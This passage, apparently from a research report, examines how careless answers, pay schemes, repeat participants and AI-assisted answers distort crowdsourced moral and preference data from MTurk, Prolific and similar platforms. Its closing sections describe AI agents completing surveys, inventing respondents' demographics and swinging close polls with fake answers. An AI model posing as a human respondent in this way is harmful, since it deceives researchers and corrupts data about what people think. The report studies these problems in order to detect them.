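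The high-reputation workers failed the screening more often than the unfiltered ones. Kay takes this to mean that many of them routinely answer carelessly and still get paid. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* likewise found that in 2024, requiring a 95% approval rate was practically no better than requiring nothing.

Kay also calculated each person's correlation across the 27 pairs. It was positive for nearly half of the people in the MTurk samples (48% and 43%), compared with 1% on Connect and nobody on Prolific. Someone who clicks at random should have a positive correlation only about half the time, so probably well over half of the MTurk workers ignored the content.

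Many of the workers may not have understood the questions. When Kay asked people whether they were a large language model, everyone on Connect and 92% of those on Prolific said no. In the unfiltered MTurk sample, 37% said yes and 27% answered "English". These answers fit Litman's account of workers with poor English better than the theory that bots were responding.

Kay concludes that nobody should trust the average MTurk dataset, which is fair for 2024 but may not apply to older datasets. Kay acknowledges that samples from many years ago might look better, and Hauser and colleagues date the serious problems to 2018. Social Chemistry 101 and ETHICS were published in 2020 and 2021, after that date but well before Kay's samples, and their creators ran their own checks.

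### How much carelessness moves a percentage

The effect on a simple percentage follows from a short formula. Let c be the share of answers that are careless. Then:

observed share = (1 − c) × true share + c × careless share

The true share is the percentage of people who would pick an option if everyone answered carefully. The careless share is the percentage of careless answers that are for that option, which is 50% when people choose at random between two options.

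Suppose 80% of people really prefer response A to response B, and careless answers split evenly between the two. If 5% of the answers are careless, the observed share preferring A is 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 50% = 78.5%, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. If 40% are careless, the share falls to 0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 50% = 68%. Both rates are realistic. Justin Sulik told the Association for Psychological Science to expect 5% to 10% junk depending on the platform, and Cuskley and Sulik put the share of workers giving unacceptable data on unfiltered MTurk at around 40%.

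An analyst who knows c can invert the formula to recover the 80%, but c is usually a guess. If the analyst assumes 30% when the real figure is 40%, the corrected share is about 76%.

Careless answers don't always split evenly between the two responses. Suppose 80% of attentive workers prefer response A, but careless workers always click the response on the left, where the software always puts the less popular one. If 40% of answers are careless, the observed share for A is 0.60 × 80% = 48%, so A appears to be the less popular response. Shuffling the positions for each worker solves this problem because the careless clicks then split evenly.

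Random answers distort estimates of rare opinions most. Suppose 1% of people hold an extreme view, and 5% of a sample answers yes or no at random. About 3.5% of the sample will appear to hold the view, and nearly three-quarters of them will have answered at random. This seems to be roughly what happened in 2020, when an online study by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19. Later replication attempts, including one by Litman and colleagues, found serious problems with the data.

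### How a correlation changes sign

When careful people's answers average at the middle of the scale, random answers can only pull a correlation towards zero. When the averages lie elsewhere, random answers can also strengthen a correlation or create one. For example, if hardly any careful people agree with either of two extreme statements, random clickers will agree with both more often than careful people do, and the statements will seem correlated. Careless people who answer in a pattern can reverse a correlation even when the averages are in the middle.

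Take two opposed statements whose true correlation is −0.5, and let c be the share of people who repeat one option. Each of them gives the same answer to both statements, so among them the correlation is 1. If the repeaters and the careful people have the same average answers and the same spread, the correlation in the whole sample is simply the weighted average:

(1 − c) × (−0.5) + c × 1 = 1.5c − 0.5

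This is zero when c is one third. When repeaters make up more than a third of the sample, people who say they talk a lot will also appear to say they rarely talk.

The weaker the true negative correlation, the fewer repeaters it takes to turn it positive. A correlation of −0.8, about what we would expect between being an extrovert and being an introvert, stays negative until repeaters make up 44% of the sample. A correlation of −0.2 turns positive at 17%. Kay's data show a broadly similar pattern, since the items about never getting sick and always having a cold had a weak negative correlation on Connect and Prolific and the strongest positive one on unfiltered MTurk.

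The threshold may be even lower in practice, because careless workers often lean towards agreeing. If they agree with both statements more than careful people do, that difference in averages adds a positive correlation between the two statements.

Straightlining, or giving the same answer to every question, is a problem for research that uses moral judgment data to study which values go together. Suppose people who care a lot about obedience actually care slightly less about personal freedom. One straightliner in every five respondents would be enough to make the two values appear positively correlated.

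### Careless answers that look like opinions

Careless answers often look like moderate ones. Douglas and colleagues gave people a personality questionnaire on a five-point scale, with equal numbers of items worded in each direction. Someone who picks the same option for every item scores exactly 3, the midpoint, because the reversed items cancel the others. The MTurk sample averaged 3.43 on agreeableness, compared with 3.92 for CloudResearch and 3.75 for Prolific. A good part of that gap probably comes from workers who answered carelessly, rather than from MTurk workers being less kind and trusting than other people.

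The same workers did not look moderate on a questionnaire about 15 conspiracy theories, all worded so that agreeing meant believing. MTurk workers averaged 3.26, while the other four samples averaged between 2.43 and 2.61. The difference remained after Douglas and colleagues adjusted for age, education, income and other traits. A habit of agreeing pushes scores towards the middle when half of the items are reversed, and towards belief when none are.

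Statistical checks can make inattentive answers look like good data. Researchers often judge a questionnaire by its reliability, which is close to 1 when people answer related items consistently. Peer and colleagues used one questionnaire with reversed items, where agreement means the opposite of what it means on the other items, and a risk-taking questionnaire without them. Among MTurk workers who had failed an attention check, reliability was about zero on the first, which made the problem obvious, but around 0.88 on the second, which looked excellent. On Prolific, the part about ethical risks even had higher reliability among people who failed the checks (0.91) than among those who passed (0.68). A moral questionnaire with no reversed items can therefore appear most reliable among people who didn't read it.

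Carelessness can also look like disagreement. If 80% of people prefer response A, two careful workers chosen at random will agree with each other 68% of the time. If 40% of answers are careless, that drops to about 56%, close to the 50% expected from random answers. A developer might take this as a sign that the question divides people and train the model to hedge, even though a large majority prefers A.

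The best example for moral judgment data comes from CloudResearch's Approved Group. CloudResearch had vetted about 165,000 MTurk workers since 2020, approving roughly 100,000 and blocking 65,000. It used other researchers' lists of workers they no longer wanted, its own surveys full of quality checks, and technical signs such as a suspicious location or software that fills in answers automatically. Hauser and colleagues, some of whom worked for CloudResearch, compared about 300 approved workers with about 300 blocked workers and about 300 recruited through MTurk's ordinary filters, a 95% approval rate and at least 100 completed tasks.

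Everyone read one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, pulling a lever kills one person and saves five. In the second, saving the five means pushing a bystander in front of the trolley. The published averages imply that about 85% of each group would pull the lever. But only 22% of approved workers would push the bystander, compared with 43% of the ordinary sample and 64% of the blocked workers.

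Without the vetting, someone could easily have reported that MTurk workers were unusually willing to kill for the greater good. Random clicking doesn't explain the blocked workers' answers, because it would have pulled the lever figure down towards 50%. More likely, many of them saw that one person dies and five live, said yes, and missed or didn't understand how the one person dies. Some may have been outside the US and held different views. The study can't separate these explanations.

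The mixture formula gives a rough estimate of how many such workers were in the ordinary sample. If 22% is the true share and 64% the careless share, an observed 43% means half the sample answered like blocked workers. The same calculation gives 53% using the attention checks and 38% using the reading questions.

### Earlier comparisons and who paid for them

Several earlier studies ranked the platforms, and for a while the rankings depended on who ran the study. Three of the five researchers behind Peer and colleagues' paper worked at Prolific. In their first round, in September 2020, they recruited about 500 people from each of five sources without any quality filters. Both attention checks were passed by 69% of participants on Prolific, about 46% on MTurk, whether recruited through Amazon or CloudResearch, and 22% on the Qualtrics and Dynata panels. An early version of the paper called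 the use of other platforms a "market failure" and possibly a "misuse of scarce research budgets".

Litman, Moss and colleagues at CloudResearch (2021) objected in *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?*, pointing out that the team had switched off CloudResearch's quality filters, some of which are on by default, and hadn't said so. Without those filters, the "CloudResearch" sample was a second MTurk sample. In a longer account, *Comparing Data Quality on CloudResearch to Prolific*, they added that Prolific's participants had received £1.50 and the others $1.50, a difference of about 42 cents at the time.

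Both objections are good. The CloudResearch team then repeated the study with its filters on and got better results than Prolific's, but it compared its new data with Prolific data the other team had already collected, which weakens the evidence. It did offer to pay for outsiders to repeat the study on both platforms.

Peer and colleagues ran their second round in March 2021 with filters on for every platform and pay much closer to equal. On an overall quality score from 0 to 7, Prolific averaged 5.87, CloudResearch 5.78 and MTurk 4.55. CloudResearch's workers were more attentive and Prolific's somewhat more honest. Prolific's staff wrote most of the paper, but it found the two platforms about equal overall. In *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, Prolific's summary for customers, Gordon (2021) kept the phrase about a market failure but applied it to MTurk's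 popularity.

Douglas and colleagues took no money from any platform, and they asked Prolific, CloudResearch and Qualtrics beforehand how to get the best data. Their requirements for a high-quality respondent included passing nearly all of the attention checks, taking at least three minutes, having a unique location and not admitting to answering badly. By this standard, 68% of the Prolific sample was high-quality, compared with 62% of CloudResearch's, 53% of Qualtrics's, 26% of MTurk's and 53% of a sample of psychology students. Each high-quality respondent cost $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch, $4.36 on MTurk and $8.17 on Qualtrics.

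The exact percentages depend heavily on the definition. One in five people on CloudResearch ticked a box saying their own data was poor, which was enough to exclude them. But the ranking of the platforms matches the second round of Peer and colleagues, and Prolific and Connect were also well ahead of unfiltered MTurk in the nine-sample comparison of 2022 and 2023, so the ranking doesn't look like an artifact of funding.

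### Whether the platform is to blame

Cuskley and Sulik think that researchers blame platforms for their own mistakes. They mainly criticize a 2022 article by Webb and Tangney, who recruited 529 people on MTurk and concluded that only 14, or 2.6%, were valid human participants. Others have widely repeated that figure as a judgment of MTurk as a whole.

Most of it is unconvincing when examined closely. Of the 529 people, 329 never took part because they were ineligible or failed a quiz about the consent form. The failure rate on that quiz was 40%, about the same as for people in laboratories. The survey could take 50 minutes, for which Cuskley and Sulik estimate the pay at about $6, and it asked for two written answers of ten sentences each. They recommend 5 to 15 minutes for an online survey and pay at least $12 an hour themselves. They compare MTurk to a newspaper's classified ads. Someone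 who hires the first people to answer an ad, without interviewing them, should expect poor results.

Bad task design is a convincing explanation for Webb and Tangney's results. It matters for preference datasets too, because comparing long chatbot responses for an hour is the sort of task that makes people stop reading. But bad task design can't explain Kay's results. Kay gave everyone the same short questionnaire for the same pay, and people on Connect and Prolific rarely contradicted themselves.

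Kay's study doesn't include MTurk with a good filter. Prolific and Connect vet their members before researchers recruit them, while Amazon did very little vetting and left it to researchers or companies like CloudResearch. Hauser and colleagues found plenty of good workers on MTurk after vetting, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Someone has to filter out careless and dishonest workers, and a dataset's documentation should record who did it and how. Naming the platform isn't enough, as the two "CloudResearch" samples from Peer and colleagues show.

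### Who is left after filtering

Filters are useful, but they also change who is in the sample, so the strictest filters may not be the best.

Suppose a sample is half older and half younger people, and 80% of the older group but only 40% of the younger group think an act is wrong. The true figure is 60%. If attention checks remove 10% of the older people and 30% of the younger ones, the figure rises to 62.5%. An analyst can correct this by weighting the groups back to their original sizes if the people removed really were careless. But if they were tired or reading in their second language, the data has lost their views, and weighting can't restore them.

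CloudResearch's vetting also appears to change who is in the sample. Compared with the standard MTurk population, its Approved Group had more women (60% against 54%) and fewer Hispanic workers (10% against 15%), Black workers (9% against 12%) and Republicans (26% against 29%). Hauser and colleagues consider this a close match, and for many purposes it is, but the share of Hispanic workers was a third lower. Some of the missing workers may have been people abroad who answered the demographic questions at random, in which case the filter made the sample more accurate. We can't tell from the percentages alone.

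Consistency checks carry a further risk for moral data because they can remove people who are honestly unsure. OConnell and colleagues showed people two of their pictures twice and asked each time whether the person's body mass index was high or low. They removed anyone who changed their answer, which excluded 76 of the 229 Prolific participants who had passed every earlier step. Some of those 76 were surely careless, but others may have found a picture borderline and answered differently the second time.

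The same thing will happen with a hard moral dilemma, because people who are torn between two answers are the most likely to switch. A filter that requires consistent answers to the dilemma removes them and keeps those with firm opinions. The population will then look more certain in the dataset, and perhaps more divided, than it really is. Checking workers with a question that has an obvious answer, such as what three times four is, avoids this problem but catches far fewer careless workers.

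## Pay, approval rules and repeated participation

Workers who read every question and tell the truth about themselves may still answer differently on different platforms, because the platforms pay them for different things. These differences are harder to spot than careless answers because no one person's data looks odd.

### What each kind of payment rewards

MTurk requesters paid a fixed amount per task, so someone who finished a $1 moral survey in five minutes instead of ten earned $12 an hour instead of $6. Prolific sets a minimum hourly rate, which researchers convert into a fixed reward based on how long they expect the study to take. The minimum protects workers from very low pay, but they still earn more per hour if they hurry.

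Community Alignment's vendor paid workers by the hour, so they gained nothing by rushing a comparison. But they had to keep satisfying the auditors to get more hours, which gave them a reason to be cautious.

Bonuses reward whatever the researcher counts as a good answer. This works for arithmetic, but a moral dilemma has no agreed answer to pay for. If participants are paid for matching the majority, they will report what they think the majority believes. Volunteers have no payment to lose and can leave as soon as they get bored.

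Workers who need the money are under the most pressure. *You Get What You Pay For* (Robertson and Yoon, 2019) cites a 2016 Pew report in which most MTurk workers earned less than $5 an hour and a quarter said the work was their main source of income.

### How fear of rejection can change a verdict

Suppose a study requires a 95% approval rate. A new MTurk worker with 96 approvals from 100 tasks would fall below that after two rejections in a row, while a worker with 9,600 approvals from 10,000 tasks would still qualify after 105. A single requester could therefore disqualify a newcomer far more easily than an experienced worker.

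Suppose a worker believes there is a one-in-fifty chance that an unusual answer will lead to a rejection, which would cost $1 now and $20 in lost future work. The expected loss is 42 cents, a large part of the payment for a $1 survey. The worker can avoid it by guessing which verdict the researcher expects and giving that one. If 30% of workers think an act is acceptable and a third of them hide that view, the dataset will show 20%. Attention checks won't catch the error, because these workers did read the question.

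Workers can't be sure that researchers won't reject their work over a moral opinion, though few would, and a sincere but strange answer can look like a failed attention check. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a thesis on paid workers who judge whether statements are true, warns researchers that workers fear having their performance measured.

Soprano also found some evidence that workers don't just supply the expected answer. Workers judged statements about COVID-19 using a search engine, and Soprano examined 24 statements that they often got wrong. In 13 cases, workers had rated the statement as more true or more false than it was, often because of how plausible it sounded. In most of these cases, they had found a fact-checking site with the correct verdict but departed from it because of their own opinion.

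### Following a rubric or giving an opinion

Some labelling jobs require workers to agree with the requester. Labelling companies often give workers a rubric, a written standard for what makes a response good, and Zhang and colleagues note that much "preference" data comes from people applying an external rubric. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors partly by how closely their rankings matched those of its own researchers.

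Having workers follow a rubric is a reasonable way to train a model to follow a policy, but the results don't show what people prefer. Suppose a rubric tells workers to favor responses that recommend seeing a doctor. If 95% of them choose such a response, they have learned the rubric well. If people giving their own opinions chose it at the same rate, it would mean that nearly everyone likes being told to see a doctor.

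Community Alignment instructed workers to rank responses by their "personal preferences, values, and interests" and to ignore social media trends and news articles, but workers still had to justify their choices to the auditors.

When annotators for one dataset follow a rubric and annotators for another give their own opinions, readers can easily mistake the effect of the instructions for a difference between the two groups of people. Developers should publish the exact instructions, because nobody can recover them from the annotators' choices.

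### Experiments that changed the pay

Robertson and Yoon tested four payment schemes on MTurk in December 2018, with 250 American workers in each group. Everyone answered the same ten questions, four in mathematics and six in logic.

| Payment | Correct answers compared with the $0.50 group |
|---|---|
| $0.50 | – |
| $0.25, plus $0.10 per correct answer | +0.58 |
| $1.50 | +0.75 |
| $1.25, plus $0.10 per correct answer | +1.05 |

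The best-paid group scored about 20% higher than the worst-paid one. Its members also took about nine minutes on average, compared with less than seven in the other groups. People on the cheap bonus scheme did nearly as well as those paid a flat $1.50, and the difference could easily be due to chance. People in the bonus group answered about six questions correctly, so they earned roughly 85 cents each.

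Robertson and Yoon ran the groups one after another instead of assigning workers at random, and they barred anyone who had already taken part. The most eager survey-takers were therefore most likely to end up in the first group, which had the lowest pay. The researchers think this would make the effect of pay look smaller than it is.

Andersen and Lau came closer to measuring preferences in *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments*. They paid MTurk workers different rates for either a short survey or a long simulated election campaign, in which people learned about candidates and then voted. Pay had no effect on attention, engagement or how people evaluated the candidates.

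The two results are compatible, because extra money can persuade someone to work through an algebra problem but gives them no obvious reason to like a different candidate. Low pay could still distort preference data, since a worker in a hurry may skim the chatbot responses and choose the one that looks best.

Very few pay experiments record moral verdicts or choices between AI responses. *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits*, for example, varied pay and bonuses for 1,798 people on Prolific to study whether they came back for later sessions. Experiments that vary the risk of rejection and then measure moral verdicts are even harder to find. Fear of rejection could plausibly change these verdicts, but nobody can yet say by how much.

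Published studies often omit the information needed to investigate this. Robertson and Yoon found 98 law articles with original MTurk surveys, and about half didn't report what they paid workers. *Are We The Baddies?* (2025) argues that researchers may be getting the data they deserve and should pay enough to show that they value people's answers. The case for decent pay doesn't depend on better data, though, and there is much stronger evidence that pay improves workers' effort than that it improves data on their opinions.

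### Paid respondents and volunteers

For *Attention Check Items and Instructions in Online Surveys* (2020), Shamon and Berning gave two German samples a questionnaire about fair earnings in December 2014. A commercial panel paid its members €1 each, while members of a noncommercial scientific panel took part unpaid.

The volunteers answered more carefully. None of them claimed to have been born before 1920, while about 7% of the paid respondents who saw that attention check failed it. They also left fewer questions blank (0.8%, against 2.3% for the paid respondents). But 20% of the volunteers quit before the end, compared with 11% of the paid respondents.

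Payment seems to keep bored people in a survey, though some become inattentive. Without payment, many leave, so volunteer surveys can lose uninterested people partway through as well as at the start.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of payment, because the samples also differed in education and age. Among those who finished, 59% of the volunteers and 20% of the paid respondents were in the highest education group, and their median ages were 34 and 45, respectively. Shamon and Berning also used judgments of fair pay only to study survey methods.

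*Paying Participants* found no difference in data quality between paid and unpaid undergraduates, or between MTurk workers and unpaid members of the community. Volunteers therefore aren't always more careful than paid participants.

### What workers on three platforms reported

*Longitudinal Loyalty* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 300 workers between April 2022 and April 2023, 100 each from MTurk, Prolific and Toloka (a marketplace for small online tasks). All had taken part in a study with repeated sessions, and they described 547 such experiences. Except for acceptable pay, the figures below are shares of those experiences, grouped by the platform where the team recruited the worker.

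| | MTurk | Prolific | Toloka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher paid after each session | 75% | 68% | 68% |
| Researcher paid only at the end | 16% | 25% | 25% |
| Researcher did both | 9% | 7% | 7% |
| Main motive: payment or bonus | 83% | 67% | 60% |
| Main motive: interest in the task | 13% | 26% | 18% |
| Main motive: learning something | 1% | 0% | 17% |
| Main motive: helping research | 3% | 7% | 4% |
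| Would do the same study again | 83% | 98% | 93% |
| Average acceptable hourly pay | $13.19 | $10.58 | $8.49 |

Money was the main motive on every platform, but interest in the task was twice as common on Prolific as on MTurk. If interested people think longer about moral questions, the two platforms could produce different answers even with identical pay. Some workers also said they came back because they liked expressing their views and being paid for it.

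These workers probably liked doing repeated studies more than most people do. The team required at least 4,000 completed tasks on MTurk and 2,000 on Prolific, and people who hated the work would have left long before reaching those totals.

About a third of the 300 participants had taken part in a repeated study on a platform other than the one where the team recruited them. Among Toloka's workers, 37% of the experiences with repeated studies had taken place on MTurk or Prolific. Datasets from different platforms can therefore share participants.

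### Experienced participants

*Fast, Cheap, and Unethical?*, an article about survey ethics and experimental philosophy, collects evidence on how often the same MTurk workers took part in research. One 2015 estimate was that a typical laboratory could reach 7,300 of MTurk's approximately 500,000 registered workers. If a laboratory ran twenty moral surveys with 500 people each, it would have 10,000 places to fill, so some workers would have to take part more than once.

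In research by Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci (2014), 85% of the most productive 1% of workers said they had seen the trolley problem before, and 88% said the same of the prisoner's dilemma, an economic game in which two players choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. These are self-reports, and people don't always remember which studies they have done.

Workers also follow particular researchers. In a 2016 study, 56% of an MTurk sample said they looked for studies by researchers they already knew, compared with 17% of a campus sample and 11% of a community sample. In *Crowdsourcing From the Worker’s Perspective* (2023), MTurk workers gave money, reminders and feelings of obligation as reasons to finish studies and return for more. A worker who feels loyal to a researcher may also want to give that researcher useful results.

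Repeated exposure can change answers in several ways, the simplest being that workers learn the solutions. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the worker has to give the price of the ball. Most people want to say ten cents, but the answer is five. Chandler and colleagues found that workers who had done more studies scored better on the original set of such puzzles but not on a new set, so they had probably learned the answers without becoming more reflective.

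Moral dilemmas have no solution to memorize, but participants can remember their earlier answers. If they repeat an old answer to a standard moral scale, moral views will look more stable than they are. Participants who have thought about a dilemma since they first saw it may give a more considered opinion instead of a first reaction. In economic games, experienced players may respond to how earlier partners treated them.

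Experience can also shrink the difference between people's answers to two versions of a question. Suppose 85% of newcomers would pull the lever in the trolley problem and 25% would push the bystander. Experienced workers remember both versions and try to be consistent, so 80% would pull the lever and 40% would push. In a sample with equal numbers of newcomers and experienced workers, the difference would be 50 points, compared with 60 among newcomers alone. Chandler and colleagues (2015) tested this more generally by having people complete the same experimental tasks twice, and found smaller effects the second time.

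But familiarity with moral dilemmas doesn't remove every effect. *Fast, Cheap, and Unethical?* cites a 2015 study in which the wording and order of dilemmas still influenced philosophers who claimed expertise in them. In 2014, Chandler and colleagues found no sign that experienced workers answered randomly more often than others.

Soprano found that returning workers spent longer on the COVID-19 statements. In the last of four rounds, they averaged 213 seconds per statement, compared with 140 seconds for that round as a whole. Their accuracy was generally similar or better. Practice may have helped, but perhaps the more careful workers were also more likely to return.

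*Fast, Cheap, and Unethical?* points out that researchers who raise pay to treat workers fairly, and recruit only people with high approval rates, will probably encourage more people to take surveys professionally. These people will have seen more of the standard questions. A researcher studying first reactions to a moral dilemma may do better to use a new dilemma than to recruit a more experienced sample.

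### When a few workers supply much of the data

On platforms where workers can do as many tasks as they like, a small group often does a large share of the work. In Chandler and colleagues' 2014 data, the busiest 10% of workers completed 41% of more than 16,000 tasks.

Suppose the busiest tenth of workers also supply 41% of the comparisons in a preference dataset. If they choose response A 80% of the time and everyone else chooses it 50% of the time, A's share of all comparisons is 0.41 × 80% + 0.59 × 50% = 62.3%. Counting every worker equally would give 53%. A reward model trained on the raw comparisons would therefore learn a clear majority preference for A that comes from the busiest workers.

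The extra answers also make the dataset look more informative than it is, because a thousand comparisons from one person provide information mostly about that person. If 100 workers divide the work as in this example, and each worker gives the same answer every time, the average is only about as precise as one from 48 people who contributed equally.

In Community Alignment, the busiest worker completed 249 conversations, nearly ten times the median of 26, but the overall imbalance was milder. Workers made a mean of about 65 comparisons each (233,319 comparisons from 3,603 workers), close to the median of 67. A few extremely busy workers would have pulled the mean well above the median. In Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data, workers averaged nearly 1,500 comparisons each, and nobody can weight workers equally because the records don't show who gave which answer.

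Many answers from each person help in fitting a model to individual users, but PRISM's median of six conversations per person is rather low for this. Zhang and colleagues therefore also offer a version of their demographically balanced data limited to people with at least ten conversations. This reduces the sample from 2,215 people to 1,850 and the American part from 350 to 275. The people excluded may have been less interested, had less free time or found the work harder, and a model tested only on the remaining people could work less well for those left out.

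## Workers' use of AI tools

Workers paid by the task gain from finishing quickly, and some worry that an unusual answer will cost them money. A chatbot helps with both, because it produces a fluent, inoffensive answer within seconds. Answers that a person took wholly or partly from an AI tool are called AI-assisted. They are largely absent from datasets collected before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, such as the Moral Machine, Social Chemistry 101 and ETHICS. PRISM and Community Alignment came later and may contain some. An AI agent, by contrast, completes a whole survey or task without a person answering.

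### What each kind of use does to a judgment

Suppose a worker reads two chatbot responses to someone whose mother can no longer live alone. She prefers the one that suggests taking the mother in, and explains, "you dont put your own mother in a home." If she then asks a chatbot to tidy up that sentence, her choice doesn't change, and a reward model trained on the choices still learns her preference. But the explanation might become "I value responses that emphasize family responsibility", which is milder and could have come from almost anyone.

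Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, think editing help of this kind wouldn't affect a study's results. That seems right for choices and ratings, but more doubtful for datasets that collect values in people's own words, as PRISM did. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite research in which even light editing by a model changed a text's meaning and voice.

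If the worker instead pastes both responses into a chatbot and asks which is better, the dataset records the chatbot's preference next to her age, religion and country. An analyst will count that preference as evidence about women like her. When people from different groups consult the same chatbot, their answers become more similar, so real differences between the groups look smaller. This distortion is a response effect if the platform's pay or rules led workers to use the chatbot.

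An AI agent may also invent the respondent's age, religion and country. This is an enrolment effect, because the sample includes respondents who don't exist. Weighting can make the distortion worse. If a study has too few people over 70 and an agent claims to be 74, the analyst will count its answers more heavily than most people's.

Ordinary quality checks are poor at catching AI-written answers, since chatbots can easily pass simple attention checks and their answers look thoughtful. For Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), researchers asked 11,114 people on a survey marketplace in November 2024 what politicians should know about their situation. When coders first sorted a sample of the replies, they put those that looked AI-written under "relevant", along with the good answers. Pew added a "probable AI" category only later.

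### The same survey on Prolific and MTurk

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on MTurk. Everyone lived in the US, had an approval rate above 98% and received $1.25.

The survey software recorded what people copied and pasted. Xu and Malkin flagged participants who copied some of the survey's text and also pasted in text from elsewhere, ignoring passages of under ten words. They also flagged anyone who pasted something for every open-ended question or admitted at the end to using AI. They promised participants that admitting it wouldn't affect their pay.

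These rules flagged 8% of the Prolific sample and 83.7% of the MTurk sample, or four people and 41.

The MTurk figure may well overstate AI use. Xu and Malkin point out that inattentive workers could say they had used AI because they were clicking at random, but this added two people at most, since the pasting rules had already caught 17 of the 19 MTurk workers who said they had used it. It's harder to know what the flagged workers pasted, because the rules would also catch someone who pasted a stock answer or a paragraph from a website. Two human readers thought that 11 of the flagged participants had written their own answers.

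About 41% of the MTurk workers also had closely related internet addresses, while nobody on Prolific did. Some of the 41 flagged participants may therefore have been one person or group using several accounts.

Xu and Malkin then blocked pasting for another 51 MTurk workers. At least 27.5% still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. In the first MTurk sample, AI-written answers may have obscured how little many workers engaged with the questions.

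Flagged participants' answers also differed significantly from everyone else's on six of nine multiple-choice questions. They were more likely to say they had flown a drone or seen one make a delivery. They were more comfortable with drones filming them in private places such as bedrooms, and with companies combining data from several encounters. They were less supportive of strict data rules for both public and private places.

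The comparison can't show whether AI tools made people look less concerned about privacy, because it can't separate AI use from the platform. It combined the two original samples with another 100 people from Prolific. Of the 46 people flagged for AI use, 41 came from MTurk, while 145 of the other 153 came from Prolific. Almost any difference between the two worker pools would therefore show up as a difference between AI users and everyone else.

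Careless clicking is another likely cause. Only 67.4% of flagged participants answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. All three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried got it right, so many flagged workers probably used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves without reading. In a preference dataset, such a worker would give a sensible explanation for a random choice.

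Four people are too few to say much about Prolific. The rules flagged one of 50 people in a ten-minute version of the survey and nobody in a version that asked participants not to use AI. These differences could easily be due to chance.

### What donated chat histories show about Prolific

Sehgal and colleagues had far more data on Prolific. They recruited 408 workers who had donated their ChatGPT histories for an earlier study and were willing to share Prolific's records of the studies they had done. These workers had made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The researchers used a language model to check the chats that took place while a submission was open and classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any of the answer. Correcting or translating an answer the worker had already thought of didn't count.

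ChatGPT contributed to 7,100 submissions, or 1.00%, with no detectable increase over more than three years. In 40% of these submissions, the worker had only one exchange with ChatGPT, so many of the other answers were probably the worker's own.

Just 21 workers, or 5%, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the overall rate falls to 0.40%. The published totals imply that even these workers used ChatGPT on only between 5% and 6% of their submissions.

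About 55% of assisted submissions, or roughly 0.55% of all submissions, included AI content for a subjective answer, such as an attitude, preference or evaluation. The rate among opinion studies could be higher, because many of the 712,930 submissions probably didn't involve opinions. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Prolific's optional detector for AI-written answers checks only free text, so it doesn't cover the choices and ratings that make up most of the data in preference datasets.

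Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. They paid for all 60 submissions in which the study's instructions had clearly prohibited AI and the researcher had decided whether to pay. PRISM's warning that participants wouldn't be paid for answers written by a language model may have discouraged some people, but workers who had done other studies had little reason to expect anyone to catch them.

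Workers report much less AI use in surveys than donated histories show. In a July 2026 survey by Sehgal and colleagues, 11% of the people asked directly said they had ever used AI to help complete a Prolific study. Others saw a list of statements, including one that they had used AI this way, and reported only how many were true, so nobody could tell which ones applied to them. Comparing their totals with those of people whose list left out the AI statement gave an estimate of 14%. Among the workers with donated histories, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one submission.

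Part of this gap comes from a difference in how often the two groups used ChatGPT. All the workers with donated histories used it at least weekly, compared with about 63% of the people surveyed. But if 68% of the weekly users surveyed had used it on a study, they alone would make up 43% of everyone surveyed, about three times the higher estimate. The workers with donated histories had also made an average of about 1,750 submissions each, which gave them many chances to use ChatGPT at least once. Some people surveyed may have forgotten a single use or decided that it didn't count.

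The 1% figure covers only weekly ChatGPT users, which probably raises it. It also leaves out other AI services, which lowers it, and 76.5% of these workers used at least one other service more than once a month. If people who use ChatGPT less than weekly never use it on studies, and workers have similar submission counts, the rate for Prolific as a whole would be about 0.6%. If other services also double AI use, the rate would be about 1.3%. Both assumptions are rough, but only much larger errors would bring the rate near the figures for MTurk.

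The heaviest AI users may also have refused to share their records. Of the 767 people who had donated chat histories, 425 agreed to share their Prolific records as well. Those who didn't agree had used ChatGPT about as often, which is reassuring but doesn't show whether they used it for studies. Sehgal and colleagues also couldn't see whether workers submitted what ChatGPT gave them.

An average over 127,000 studies can hide big differences between tasks. AI use was more likely in longer submissions, so a dataset like PRISM, which took participants 70 minutes on average, may contain more AI-assisted answers than the overall rate suggests. The rate for data-labelling companies could be higher or lower, because they pay by the hour and audit written explanations, and workers who write English poorly have a good reason to get help with these explanations.

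### Westwood's warning about AI agents

In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues tested nine AI agents early in the year and found that agents can now complete surveys cheaply. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, had warned about such agents in a November 2025 article. He argued in its abstract, reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a person.

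According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), adding between 10 and 52 fake responses to any of seven national polls before the 2024 election would have changed which candidate was ahead. So few were needed because the polls were so close. If 80% of people prefer one chatbot response to another, a few dozen fake answers in a large sample won't reverse the result. But in preference datasets, often only a few workers judge each pair of responses, and when three workers split two to one, a single AI answer can change which response wins.

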